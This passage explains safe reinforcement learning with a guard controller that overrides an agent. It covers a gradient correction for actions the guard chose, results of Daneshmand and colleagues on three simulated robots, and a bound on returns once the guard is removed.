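where mₜ is 1 if the agent chose the action and 0 if the guard did. The return still covers the whole episode. The estimate is correct for the guarded policy because changing the agent's parameters doesn't change how the guard behaves in a given state. PGPE needs no such correction, because it does not use the probabilities of single actions.

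Daneshmand and colleagues tested their method on three simulated robots, with ten runs each. Compared with PPO without a guard, it reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21, with equal or better final rewards. On the hardest robot, where 8.7% of the guard's interventions still ended in a fall, all ten runs reached the target reward, compared with two of ten without the correction. Part of the gain on that robot came from also having the agent imitate the guard's successful recoveries. The comparison also assumes that a working recovery controller already exists.

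A policy that has learned with a guard may not be safe without one. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference in return by

2 r_max β / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and β is the discounted share of steps that the policy would spend outside the safe region on its own. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, returns lie between −100 and 100. A β of 0.1% allows a difference of up to 20 points, and at 1% the bound says nothing. The agent also cannot measure β during training, because the guard always steps in first. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore intend the guard to stay on after training.
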